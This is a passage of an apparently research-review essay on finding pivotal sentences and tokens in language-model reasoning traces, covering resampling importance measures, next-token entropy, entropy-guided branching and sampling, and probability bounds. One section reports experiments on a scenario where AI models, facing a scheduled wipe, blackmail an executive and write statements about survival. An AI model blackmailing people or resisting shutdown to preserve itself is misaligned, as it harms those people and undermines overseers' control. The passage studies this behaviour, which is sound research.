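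GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. About 33 per cent were calculations, 20 per cent recalled facts, 16 per cent plans and 14 per cent "uncertainty management", which covers expressions of doubt and backtracking, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier". On average, plans and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts.

An older measure of importance, based on forced answers, gives a different result. The researcher interrupts the trace, adds words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the model's immediate answer. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times after every sentence and measured how much each sentence changed the forced answers. By this measure, calculations ranked as the most important. A forced answer changes when a result appears in the trace, even if an earlier plan had made that calculation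 almost inevitable. Resampling with full rollouts attributes the effect to the plan instead, because the model can still carry out the plan before it answers.

The researchers repeated the resampling with R1-Distill-Llama-8B and found the same pattern. This check is limited because they used the same ten problems and this model was also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also finds many planning and self-reflective sentences among the influential ones in a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. It uses the model's attention to earlier sentences as an indicator of influence, which takes less compute than rollouts.

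Part of the difference between categories may come from position, since a sentence can only change an answer that is not yet settled. Sentences that set up the problem come early and have fairly high importance, while statements of the final answer come late and have the lowest. Noise, however, should work against the finding, because it inflates the scores of calculations more than those of plans. The model tends to repeat a calculation in similar words when it resamples it, which leaves few dissimilar replacements and makes the score noisier.

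Planning may matter less outside mathematics. In a five-day project, *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the method to 18 invented criminal cases with ambiguous evidence. In one case, police find 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat. The law presumes an intent to sell above 28 grams, but the man says he bought in bulk for himself. Some single sentences greatly changed the odds of a guilty verdict, but they were mostly recalled facts, not plans. The researchers suggest that a verdict depends more on gathering facts than on choosing a procedure. But recalled facts were also very common in these traces, so they could make up most of the anchors even if each one mattered no more than a plan.

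### Twenty bits or nineteen

In one MATH problem, the task is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

In the trace that Bogdan and colleagues examine, the model multiplies five by four at sentence 8 and gets 20. At sentence 12 it writes that it should check this, perhaps by looking for a leading zero. That is the right idea, but the share of correct rollouts falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13 the model proposes calculating the number in decimal and finding how many bits it needs. The share of correct rollouts jumps, and no other sentence has a higher counterfactual importance.

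The model does the calculation later. At sentence 32 it gets 419,430, which lies between 2^18 = 262,144 and 2^19 = 524,288, and at sentence 41 it concludes that the number has 19 bits. Forced answers don't reveal the change of plan at sentence 13 because the only answer in the text at that point is 20, and a model that has to answer immediately can't carry out its new plan.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote when they resampled at this point. "Let me try converting the number to decimal first" led to the correct answer, but it is the same plan as the original sentence 13, which illustrates why the comparison needs a filter. Another sentence, which begins with the first digit, "6, which in binary is 0110", led to a wrong answer even though it spells out the zero that matters. Each example is a single rollout, so it can't be used to estimate how often such a sentence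 leads to the correct answer.

After reaching 19 with the new plan, the model returns to 20 several times, checks its arithmetic, and eventually attributes the difference to the leading zeros. The rollouts don't all end in the correct answer until after sentence 73.

The filter can hide the effect of one wrong digit. In another trace, the problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model counts 187 and 98, and answers 89. The answer should be 90, because there are 188 4s. The model missed one in the units place, counting 48 instead of 49. A replacement sentence with 49 would probably have an embedding very close to the original's, so the filter would discard it as a paraphrase. Counterfactual importance therefore compares a calculation mainly with sentences about something else. This could make calculations look less important than they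 are, which is a good reason not to treat the result as evidence that arithmetic slips are harmless.

Bogdan and colleagues also measure how much one sentence changes the chance that a later one appears, which would be difficult to do with tokens. They count any sentence with a similar enough meaning as the same sentence. In the same trace, after the model writes "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", the chance of various later checks rises by 25 to 32 percentage points. One of those checks concerns the 4s in the hundreds place, where the count was already right.

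### When deleted content comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't necessarily keep its content out of the text. If sentence 10 states a plan and is replaced, the model may write the same plan at sentence 15 and reach the same answer. The plan then looks unimportant, although the model may have needed it to reach the answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, addresses this problem and also traces the effect of hidden hints.

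They call a sentence resilient if its content keeps coming back, and they measure this as follows:

1. Resample the text from the position of the sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text whose meaning is closest to the original.
3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, add one to the score, move to that sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when no sufficiently similar sentence appears, or after a fixed number of rounds.

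The resilience score is the number of rounds the content survives. Macar and colleagues then define a stricter importance, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | nothing like S appears from its position on) ‖ p(outcome | S) ]

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. A model plays Alex, an AI system at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will wipe Alex in seven minutes, at 5 p.m. The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B, and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model judged whether each ending was blackmail or something milder, such as a professional appeal or acceptance.

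Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every kind of sentence. With the stricter measure, plans, such as one to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, mattered more than other sentences, and they were also hard to remove.

However, the stricter measure has a selection bias because it uses only rollouts in which the content never returned. A trace with no plan for blackmail anywhere is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever effect the removed sentence had. Plans therefore score high partly because a model usually writes down a plan before acting on it.

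### Does stated self-preservation lead to blackmail?

Many of the traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take as the reason for the blackmail. Macar and colleagues found that these sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, a divergence that would correspond to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points if there were two equally likely outcomes.

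The selection problem makes this result more convincing. Even if statements about survival had no effect, rollouts without them could easily have ended in blackmail at a different rate from the others, but the rates were almost the same. The labelling instructions also gave self-preservation priority over every other category, so a plan that emphasized survival counted as self-preservation. This should have raised the category's importance. In a separate test, adding statements about survival to the traces barely changed the rate of blackmail.

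The exact figures should be read with some caution. With two equally likely outcomes and 100 rollouts on each side, chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.01, several times the reported values. Either the researchers pooled or smoothed the counts, or the ending was already almost certain at many of these sentences, so no sentence there could have had much effect.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements are more like after-the-fact justifications than causes. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) instead explains the same kind of blackmail by arguing that a model reasons it can't achieve its assigned goal if it is shut down, so it protects itself.

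Both explanations could be true, because removing a sentence about survival doesn't remove the situation that prompted it. Every rollout still begins with the emails about the wipe and an instruction to analyse what the situation means for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. A model could act to preserve itself without writing that it wants to. But the experiment does make it unlikely that the written statements drive the decision. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't regard it as definitive evidence about whether current models preserve themselves. For someone monitoring a model's reasoning, the most alarming sentence in a trace may have little effect on what the model does next.

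### Why handwritten replacements can mislead

Generating 100 rollouts and searching them for a suitable replacement is laborious. Researchers could write one instead, as they often did in earlier studies. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy, meaning the model would be unlikely to produce it at that point. An on-policy replacement is one the model could plausibly have written itself.

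The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy sentences by adding ones that might deter a model from blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand and took others from other models or from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many continuations from the prefix and selected those with the desired meaning. The off-policy sentences generally had little effect on the rate of blackmail. The on-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar when the researchers inserted the sentences at random positions.

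A language model processes only the text, so a sentence would have the same effect whether the model generated it or a researcher typed it in. The advantage of on-policy sentences must therefore come from what they say and how well they fit the context. In one trace, the researchers added the off-policy sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a remark about Kyle's passcode, and the model carried on about the passcode. In another, the model had suggested that Kyle's lover might have the passcode. The on-policy sentence "However, that's speculative" cast doubt on that particular idea, and the model turned to writing to the board instead. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the failure of off-policy edits to error correction, in which the model treats a sentence as not its own or not relevant and then ignores or overwrites it.

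But one continuation is weak evidence, and the researchers also list a case with the same speculation and added sentence where they saw no effect.

They also classified what happened immediately after each insertion. The table gives the share of sentences that had no visible effect and the share after which the model substantially changed its plan.

| Task | No effect, handwritten | No effect, on-policy | Change of plan, handwritten | Change of plan, on-policy |
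|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored handwritten sentences twice as often as on-policy ones, but it changed its plan almost as often after the handwritten ones. In mathematics the order reversed, although on-policy sentences still had the larger average effect on a five-point scale, 3.84 against 3.49. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The case against handwritten edits therefore applies mainly to decisions like the one Alex faces.

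Choosing words with high probability under the model isn't enough either. When the researchers had an AI agent construct sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, the results were still weaker than with on-policy resampling.

### What the larger unit gains and hides

Because sentences have recognizable meanings, researchers can combine evidence from many texts. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B's decisions about whether to invite a job applicant to an interview. They generated 500 traces for each version of eight résumés and resampled only once from every sentence. One rollout gives almost no evidence about a single sentence's effect, so they grouped similar sentences and averaged the effects in each group. Remarks that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points. The sentence "He's bilingual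 in English and Spanish" lowered it by 5.9 points for one résumé.

A sentence's effect on the decision isn't always what a reader would expect. Macar and colleagues report that describing an applicant as overqualified tends to lead to a no. "So maybe he's too senior" did lower the chance of a yes, but "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it slightly for four of the eight résumés. "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always precedes a no but has almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text has already determined it. Counting how often each sentence appears with each decision would have made this one look like one of the most important.

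Text does not always divide cleanly into sentences. The groups in the résumé experiment include "Manager." and "He has a B.", where the "B." is presumably the start of a university degree cut off at the full stop. Multi-line calculations and computer programs have no obvious sentences.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that resampling takes too much computation and isn't local enough to show which earlier parts of a trace a given sentence depends on, since it replaces the rest of the trace instead of explaining the text that is there. The paper also says that resampling doesn't attribute one unit to another, which overlooks Bogdan and colleagues' measurements of how one sentence affects the chance that a later one appears. The point about locality is fair, because those measurements include every indirect effect and so can't separate a direct dependence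 on a sentence from one that passes through others.

The most obvious limitation of resampling whole sentences is that it doesn't show where within a sentence the odds change. In the problem with the 19 bits, the original sentence 13 starts with "Alternatively", and all five listed replacements start with "Let me". The odds may have changed at the first word, or only when the model wrote "decimal". In the anatomy question from the previous section, a sentence map would show the rise in the chance of success but not how improbable the decisive word was.

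For the plain, unfiltered map, the relation between the two units is exact. If a sentence runs from token m to token n, its step is the sum of the steps of its tokens:

o_{n+1} − o_m = (o_{m+1} − o_m) + … + (o_{n+1} − o_n)

A sentence map contains only the values of a token map at the ends of sentences. A large step between two sentence ends therefore comes from either one large step or several smaller ones at the tokens in between. Steps in opposite directions cancel out, so a sentence map can miss them, as pivotal token search can.

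This suggests resampling by sentence first, then by token within any sentence that causes a large shift in the outcome distribution. For an average sentence halfway through one of Bogdan and colleagues' traces, the second stage would take about 6 million tokens at 100 rollouts per token, compared with nearly 900 million for the whole trace. This method would find the word responsible for a large shift, but it would still miss two words in the same sentence whose effects cancel out.

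## The case that next-token entropy marks the forks well enough

Even the two-stage search, which tests sentences first and then tokens, uses several million tokens for a single trace, and a training run produces many thousands of traces. Entropy needs no rollouts and is available while the model is still writing, so a program can use it to decide on the spot whether to explore an alternative. Finding out where the alternative leads would take dozens of rollouts.

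Entropy can mark the forks well enough even if some high-entropy tokens aren't forks. Forks only need to be so much more common among high-entropy tokens that a method concentrating on those tokens does nearly as well as one given the forks' locations. Wang and colleagues found that the model has practically no alternative at about half of the positions, which helps because a search can skip those positions with little loss.

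### Which words the model is unsure about

Wang and colleagues calculated the average entropy of each token that appeared more than 100 times. The averages were highest for words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that introduce an assumption or a definition, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". They were lowest for word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens set the direction of the model's reasoning and low-entropy tokens continue in that direction.

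High next-token entropy plausibly marks a fork where a model chooses between "suppose" and "thus", since "suppose" introduces a new assumption and "thus" draws a conclusion. This is less plausible where "thus" competes with "so", which means nearly the same thing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) raises this objection with "company" and "company's", and uses entropy only to shortlist positions for rollouts.

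### More or less randomness at these tokens

Wang and colleagues also tested the idea by giving the fifth of tokens with an entropy above 0.672 a different temperature from the rest:

T_t = T_high if H_t > 0.672, and T_low otherwise

They set separate temperatures for high-entropy tokens and the rest, kept one at 1 while varying the other, and measured accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at the other tokens. Raising it moderately at high-entropy tokens improved accuracy, while raising it at the others could make the model write nonsense.

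Part of this contrast would appear even if none of the tokens were forks. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99.9 per cent and spreads the remaining 0.1 per cent evenly over 100 others. Lowering the temperature changes almost nothing, because there is hardly any randomness to remove. But raising it to 2 reduces the top token's probability to 76 per cent, so the model picks one of the others about a quarter of the time. If this happens at a large share of positions, the text becomes incoherent.

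The more informative result is that accuracy drops when the model has less randomness at high-entropy tokens. This shows that randomness at these tokens collectively helps the model find correct answers, but not that the outcome depends on any particular one. A 10,000-token text has about 2,000 high-entropy tokens, and the experiment changes the temperature at all of them at once, so the benefit could come from a handful. Removing the randomness at a fork may also leave average accuracy unchanged. If a token sends half of the rollouts to the right answer and half to a wrong one, removing the randomness there makes the model always get some questions right and always get others wrong.

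*EP-GRPO* (2026), which proposes a training method, tests the question more directly by changing the tokens themselves. The researchers took a trained model's solutions and replaced either the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy or the 5 per cent with the lowest. Replacing the high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the low-entropy ones. They suggest that a wrong strategic decision undermines everything after it, whereas the model can use context to correct an error in a calculation.

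This is good evidence that high-entropy tokens matter more as a group. But the replacements were random, so many may have been tokens the model would never have written there, which makes them poor evidence about forks. Randomly replacing "suppose" may also do more damage than replacing the end of a half-written word simply because the word ending is easy to guess from the letters before it.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

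Wang and colleagues' best-known result comes from training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and the gain over training on all tokens was larger for larger models. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 66.6 to 70.7 for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.4 to 64.4 for the 14-billion one, and from 53.7 to 54.2 for the 8-billion one. Training the 8-billion model on only the other 80% of tokens made it much worse.

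To see what this says about forks, it helps to know how much a token can contribute to training. The update pushes on the logit z_w of the token the model wrote, and the strength of the push depends on the probability the token already had:

∂ log p(w) / ∂z_w = 1 − p(w)

One minus the probability is 0.001 for a token at 99.9 per cent and 0.5 for one at 50 per cent, so near-certain tokens contribute little to the update, whether or not the answer depends on them. *What Broke & Why* compares a model before and after reinforcement learning at 2,048 token positions in mathematics problems. The rank correlation between a token's entropy and the amount of change was 0.95, and the top 5 per cent of tokens by entropy accounted for half of all the change. We would expect a strong relation like this from the formula alone. It shows which tokens training changes most, and these are not necessarily the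 tokens that determine the answer.

Later attempts to repeat the training result have had mixed success. In *Entropy Is Not Enough*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on AIME 2024. Training on the top 10 or 20 per cent of tokens by entropy beat training on all tokens, and clearly beat training on a random selection of the same size.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base and got a different result:

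| Tokens used in training | AIME | MATH | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 71.8 | 34.4 |
| Random 20% | 8.1 | 70.9 | 33.7 |
| Top 20% by next-token entropy | 1.8 | 74.4 | 34.4 |

The average for the high-entropy tokens varied by about 1.1 points between runs, so the three averages are practically the same. A random fifth of the tokens is almost enough, probably because so many updates are redundant. We can therefore infer little about entropy from the finding that a model can learn from 20 per cent of its tokens. The gains over full training still need explaining, but they were large only in the two bigger models. At 8 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues also found almost no gain. The poor AIME score is harder to reconcile with their results, because they found the greatest benefit on difficult problems.

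Jin and colleagues also tried the method on questions about images, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it didn't help. The average score over seven benchmarks was 57.1 with all tokens and 56.5 with the fifth that had the highest entropy, which was barely better than a random selection. To find out why, they added noise to each image and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Of the fifth of tokens that depended most on the image, 41 per cent were not in the highest-entropy fifth. A clear image rules out alternatives, so the model is often confident where it reads something off the image. When the researchers selected tokens by both image dependence and entropy, the average rose to 58.8.

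Low-entropy tokens also matter in distillation, where a small model writes text and learns from a larger model's probabilities for each token. *TIP* (2026) reports that training on half of the tokens, chosen by the small model's entropy, matched or beat training on all of them on most benchmarks. On MATH, one small Qwen3 model improved from 76.7 to 78.6. Training on smaller selections often did worse than training on all tokens. The paper's explanation is that selecting by entropy misses tokens where the small model is confident and the larger one disagrees.

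Studies that shorten reasoning traces also have inconsistent results. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews this work and finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks or only uncertainty. In one study with 50 test samples, removing up to 80 per cent of the low-entropy steps left accuracy unchanged, while removing high-entropy or random steps reduced it sharply. In another, discarding high-entropy tokens improved accuracy.

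### Branching where the model is unsure

If high-entropy tokens are where a text can take different directions, they should be good places to try more than one direction. Several methods do this while the model generates its answer. How much evidence they provide depends on what the researchers compared them with.

The usual way to get a variety of answers is to sample, say, 32 of them independently. *EAGER* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single text instead. When the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens exceeds a threshold, usually around 2, the program splits the text into two copies. One continues with the most likely token and the other with the second most likely. Splitting stops at 32 copies. The method saves a lot of computation because the copies share everything before the split, and an easy question may never lead to a split. An extended version uses some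 of the saved computation on questions that reached 32 copies.

With independent sampling, Qwen3-4B found the correct answer at least once for 80 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems. The basic version of EAGer reached 77 per cent with about half the tokens, and the extended version reached 80 per cent with about 70 per cent of the tokens. On another competition, the score of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 57 per cent to 43 with the basic version and to 50 with the extended one, while GPT-oss-20B's score rose from 63 to 70 with both. The largest improvements that Scalena and colleagues report come from another version, which can't be fairly compared with independent sampling because it uses the correct answers to decide which questions get more attempts.

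These figures show that the method saves tokens, but they don't isolate the effect of entropy. EAGer differs from independent sampling in where the texts diverge, how much text they share and how many texts the program generates. A version that splits equally often at random positions would separate these effects. Scalena and colleagues also report a correlation of about −0.55 between the height of the entropy peaks in a model's answers to a question and the share of those answers that are correct. This correlation is across questions rather than positions, and it shows that the model's predictions are less certain on questions it tends to get wrong.

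*Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2025) has a more useful control. The method starts from beam search, which here keeps the four most promising partial solutions, generates four possible next steps for each, and uses a second model to score all 16. The modified version generates only one next step per solution unless the entropy exceeds a threshold. If it does, the program returns to the first token above the threshold and generates four alternatives from there. When this happens in only one of the four solutions, the program generates seven candidates instead of 16.

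Across six models and five sets of mathematics and finance questions, the gated version scored higher than full beam search in 20 of the 30 combinations, lower in eight and the same in two. It was also 31 to 75 per cent faster on the mathematics benchmarks. It did worst with the smallest Llama model, scoring lower on three of the five sets. So branching at low-entropy steps adds little, which is the part of the case for entropy that these methods support best. That doesn't mean every high-entropy step is worth branching at.

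As motivation, the same researchers report that 39 of 50 entropy spikes coincided with a flawed step of reasoning. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often steps elsewhere were flawed, because small models make many mistakes. A flawed step also isn't necessarily a fork, since the model might have made the same mistake after any likely alternative token.

The clearest test of position comes from DART, a method for training reasoning models to run short Python programs while they think (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*). During training, the system finds the six highest-entropy positions among those that directly follow the end of a clause, excluding the last 20 per cent of the text. It picks one where a hint to write code fits well, inserts the hint, and lets the model continue. Repeating this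 produces a tree of solutions with and without code, and training rewards the branches that do better than their neighbours.

The researchers then chose the positions at random and left the other settings unchanged. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 73.5 to 66.8 per cent on AIME 2024, from 65.6 to 60.3 on AIME 2025, and from 66.7 to 61.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

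These are large differences, but the random version may have had a disadvantage unrelated to entropy. The researchers write that it kept the rule about the last 20 per cent, but they don't mention the rule about clauses. If random positions could fall in the middle of a clause, the hints would have interrupted the model's reasoning. The scores are consistent with this, since the model scored 66.0 on GPQA Diamond before this training and did worse after training with random positions. A comparison with random clause endings would show how much of the advantage is due to entropy.

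### Cutting at jumps in entropy

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, provide the most developed version of the case, with a method, a theorem and two tests of whether entropy finds decisions. Their aim is to get better answers from a model without training it. They want to sample whole texts x from what they call the power distribution:

Π(x) ∝ p(x)^α

Here p(x) is the model's probability for the complete text, and α is usually 4. This favours texts to which the model already gives high probability, and these tend to be correct more often.

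Lowering the temperature doesn't have the same effect, because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a text starts with A 40 per cent of the time and with B 60 per cent of the time. A has a single possible ending, and B has ten equally likely ones. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 picks A only 16 per cent of the time. Under the power distribution with α = 4, A has more than 99 per cent of the probability, because its one complete text is far more likely than any of the ten that start with B.

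Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, since that would require adding up all possible texts. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm gets around this by repeatedly revising one text:

1. Choose a position m in the current text x and cut the text there.
2. Keep the part before the cut and have the model write a new ending, which gives a new text x′.
3. Accept x′ with a probability that depends on how the two texts compare. Otherwise keep x.

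An earlier version by Karan and Du chose the cut uniformly at random. Zhou and colleagues argue that most such cuts land in the middle of routine work and change only details. To switch from a proof by induction to one by contradiction, the sampler has to go back to where the model chose the method. They therefore cut where entropy has just risen:

Δ_t = max(0, H_t − H_{t−1})

λ(t; x) ∝ Δ_t^β

The sampler uses the rise in entropy because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, and the start of that stretch is the best place to cut. The exponent β is 4, which strongly favours the largest jumps. If a text had only three jumps, of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the sampler would choose the largest 94 per cent of the time.

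The acceptance rule corrects for this preference:

A = min{ 1, [p(x′) / p(x)]^α · [λ(m; x′) / λ(m; x)] · [q(old ending) / q(new ending)] }

The function q gives the probability of writing an ending after the shared beginning. With the correction, the sampler approaches the same power distribution whichever positions it cuts at most often, provided that every position has at least a small chance of being chosen. Poorly chosen cuts only make it slower. The entropies come from calculations the sampler has to do anyway.

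This makes uniform cutting an unusually clean control, because everything else is identical. In the main comparison of five models on four benchmarks, entropy cuts scored higher in all 20 cases, often by less than a point. Zhou and colleagues tested six of these cases for statistical significance, using paired runs whose scores differ slightly from the main ones:

| Model | Benchmark | Uniform cuts | Entropy cuts | p-value |
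|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 72.1 | 78.3 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval (programming) | 60.3 | 58.7 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2026 | 9.5 | 13.1 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | HumanEval (programming) | 75.8 | 79.3 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2026 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 0.75 |

Two of the six differences are significant, and both would remain so after correcting for the six comparisons. Entropy is clearly a better guide than chance in some settings, but in the others the benefit is small or absent.

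### Why fewer decisions could mean fewer steps

The theorem concerns the mixing time, which is the number of revisions the sampler needs before its texts follow the power distribution to within an error ε. Zhou and colleagues picture all possible texts as a tree. At most tokens there is only one way to continue, and at k tokens along each path the tree branches. The text has T tokens, and the first branch is at token b_1. They prove that

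steps with entropy cuts ≤ e^{2η} · k · log(1/ε)

steps with uniform cuts ≥ c · T / b_1

where c depends only on ε, and η measures how far the probabilities are from treating all paths equally.

The proof is easiest to follow when η is 0. The entropy rule is then equally likely to choose each of the k branches, so it cuts at the first branch with probability 1/k. Cutting there resamples every decision, and the new text is a fresh draw from the power distribution. The chance of no such cut after n steps is (1 − 1/k)^n, which shrinks quickly once n exceeds k. A uniform cut can change the first decision only if it lands at or before token b_1, which happens with probability b_1/T.

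In a text of 3,000 tokens with 20 branches, the first at token 10, entropy cuts bring the error below 0.05 within 60 steps, while uniform cuts take 300 steps on average to reopen the first branch once. If the first branch is at token 300, uniform cuts reopen it about every ten steps, and the theorem no longer shows an advantage for entropy.

Zhou and colleagues assume that entropy finds the decisions, so their theorem isn't evidence that it does. One of their conditions is that entropy jumps by the same amount at every branch and nowhere else. They also define a branch as any position with more than one possible next token. A choice between "so" and "therefore" counts as one, so k is the number of uncertain tokens, not the number of forks.

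### Do the jumps fall on decisions?

Zhou and colleagues tested the assumption by resampling. For each of 500 mathematics problems, they generated one solution, then picked five positions from the 10 per cent with the largest entropy jumps and five from the 10 per cent with the smallest. They sampled 16 new endings from each position. The number of different final answers averaged 63 per cent of the number of endings after large jumps and 47 per cent after small ones. The wording of the endings also varied about a third more after large jumps.

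The variety of answers from a prefix measures how open the outcome still is at position t, which is a property of o_t, not of the step from o_t to o_{t+1}. It is therefore less direct evidence that large jumps mark branching points than they claim. Suppose a text's answer depends entirely on token 100. Rollouts from token 50 will produce just as many different answers as rollouts from token 100, because they all pass through the same decision, and variety falls only after it. If large jumps tend to come earlier in a solution than small ones, that alone could produce the gap between 63 and 47 per cent.

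The figure for small jumps is also surprisingly high, which means seven or eight different answers in 16 attempts from positions the method treats as the least worth cutting. Many of those positions may not be routine, because Δ_t is 0 whenever entropy falls, even if it falls from a very high level to a fairly high one.

In the second test, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, the text around each cut without revealing which method had chosen it. The model judged whether the solution could have taken a different approach there or made a different substantive choice, such as another equation or intermediate goal. On mathematics problems, 19.6 per cent of entropy cuts fell on such decision points, against 5.6 per cent of uniform cuts. On programming problems, 29.0 per cent of entropy cuts did, against 9.3 per cent of uniform cuts. The rates were higher in the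 quarter of entropy cuts with the largest jumps, at 34 per cent in mathematics and 51 per cent in programming.

Entropy jumps make a cut about three times as likely to land on a decision, but about four out of five cuts in mathematics still don't. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the labels are imperfect and come from a single model. The labels depend on the text around the cut, not on where other choices would have led, so a choice between two methods that both produce the right answer counts as a decision point even though it isn't a fork.

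## What entropy can say about the outcome in principle

Elementary probability limits how loosely entropy and outcome can be related, and how much an outcome can change where entropy is low.

### How far one token can move the map

Let p be the probability of the token the model actually wrote, and let ō be the average outcome distribution after all the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Because o_t averages over the possible next tokens,

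o_t = p · o_{t+1} + (1 − p) · ō

and the step on the map is

o_{t+1} − o_t = (1 − p) · (o_{t+1} − ō)

The total variation distance of such a step is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If the only outcomes are right and wrong, it is the change in the chance of success. Since the distance between o_{t+1} and ō is at most 1,

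TV(o_{t+1}, o_t) ≤ 1 − p

A token with a probability of 99 per cent can move an exact map by at most one percentage point, whatever the model writes afterwards. Nearly all rollouts from just before the token contain it, so o_t already includes its effect. If a model is bound to make an arithmetic slip, its chance of success is already low before the slip, and the map barely changes at the wrong digit.

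When the entropy is low, one token has nearly all the probability. The top token has more than 99 per cent if the entropy is below 0.056 nats, and more than 99.8 per cent for the half of Wang and colleagues' tokens with an entropy below 0.01 nats. When the model writes the top token at a position below 0.01 nats, the map can move by at most about 0.13 of a percentage point.

The limit, which ruled out many of Ko and colleagues' cliff tokens, also casts doubt on a trend they report. They call a cliff "deterministic" if the token was the model's most likely choice and the entropy was below 0.056 nats. Deterministic cliffs made up 9 per cent of the total for the smallest Llama model and 48 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and the share rose with size in both families. Ko and colleagues conclude that larger models fail less often through unlucky draws and more often through errors they are nearly certain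 to make, but it seems more likely that false alarms make up more of the cliffs in larger models. When they trained models to avoid individual cliff tokens, the deterministic ones also brought smaller gains than the others.

The p in the formula has to be the probability the sampler uses, after any change of temperature and any cut-off for unlikely tokens. Using that probability doesn't reconcile the deterministic cliffs with the formula, because Ko and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 1 or below, which cannot make a top token less probable.

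### Checking a reported jump

The same average gives a sharper test when the chance of success rises from s to s′. The written token alone contributes p · s′ to the average s, so s is at least p · s′, and p is at most s/s′.

In the anatomy question, the token "anterior" had a probability of 14 per cent and raised the chance of success from about 30 to about 80 per cent. A rise of that size requires a probability of at most 0.30/0.80, or 37.5 per cent, so the figures are compatible. They also show how the model would have done without the token. If x is the average chance of success after the alternatives,

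0.14 × 0.80 + 0.86 × x = 0.30

which gives x ≈ 0.22. Had the model written something else, its chance would on average have slipped from 30 to 22 per cent, a change that nobody could detect with 20 rollouts per token. The same position produces a dramatic jump on one base path and may look like nothing on another. The 22 per cent is approximate, because the success rates are rough and the sampler ran at a temperature of 0.6, which the reported 14 per cent may not include.

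### Entropy as a ceiling

The 1 − p limit concerns one token. To describe a position, one can average over the tokens the model might write there and ask how much the choice reveals about the outcome. Mutual information measures this:

I_t = Σ_w p(w) · D_KL(o_{t,w} ‖ o_t)

D_KL is the divergence that Bogdan and colleagues use to compare answers with and without a sentence. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this quantity for the actions of a learning agent and the rewards that follow. For a language model, the action is the next token. The same quantity can be written as

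I_t = H_t − H(token | outcome)

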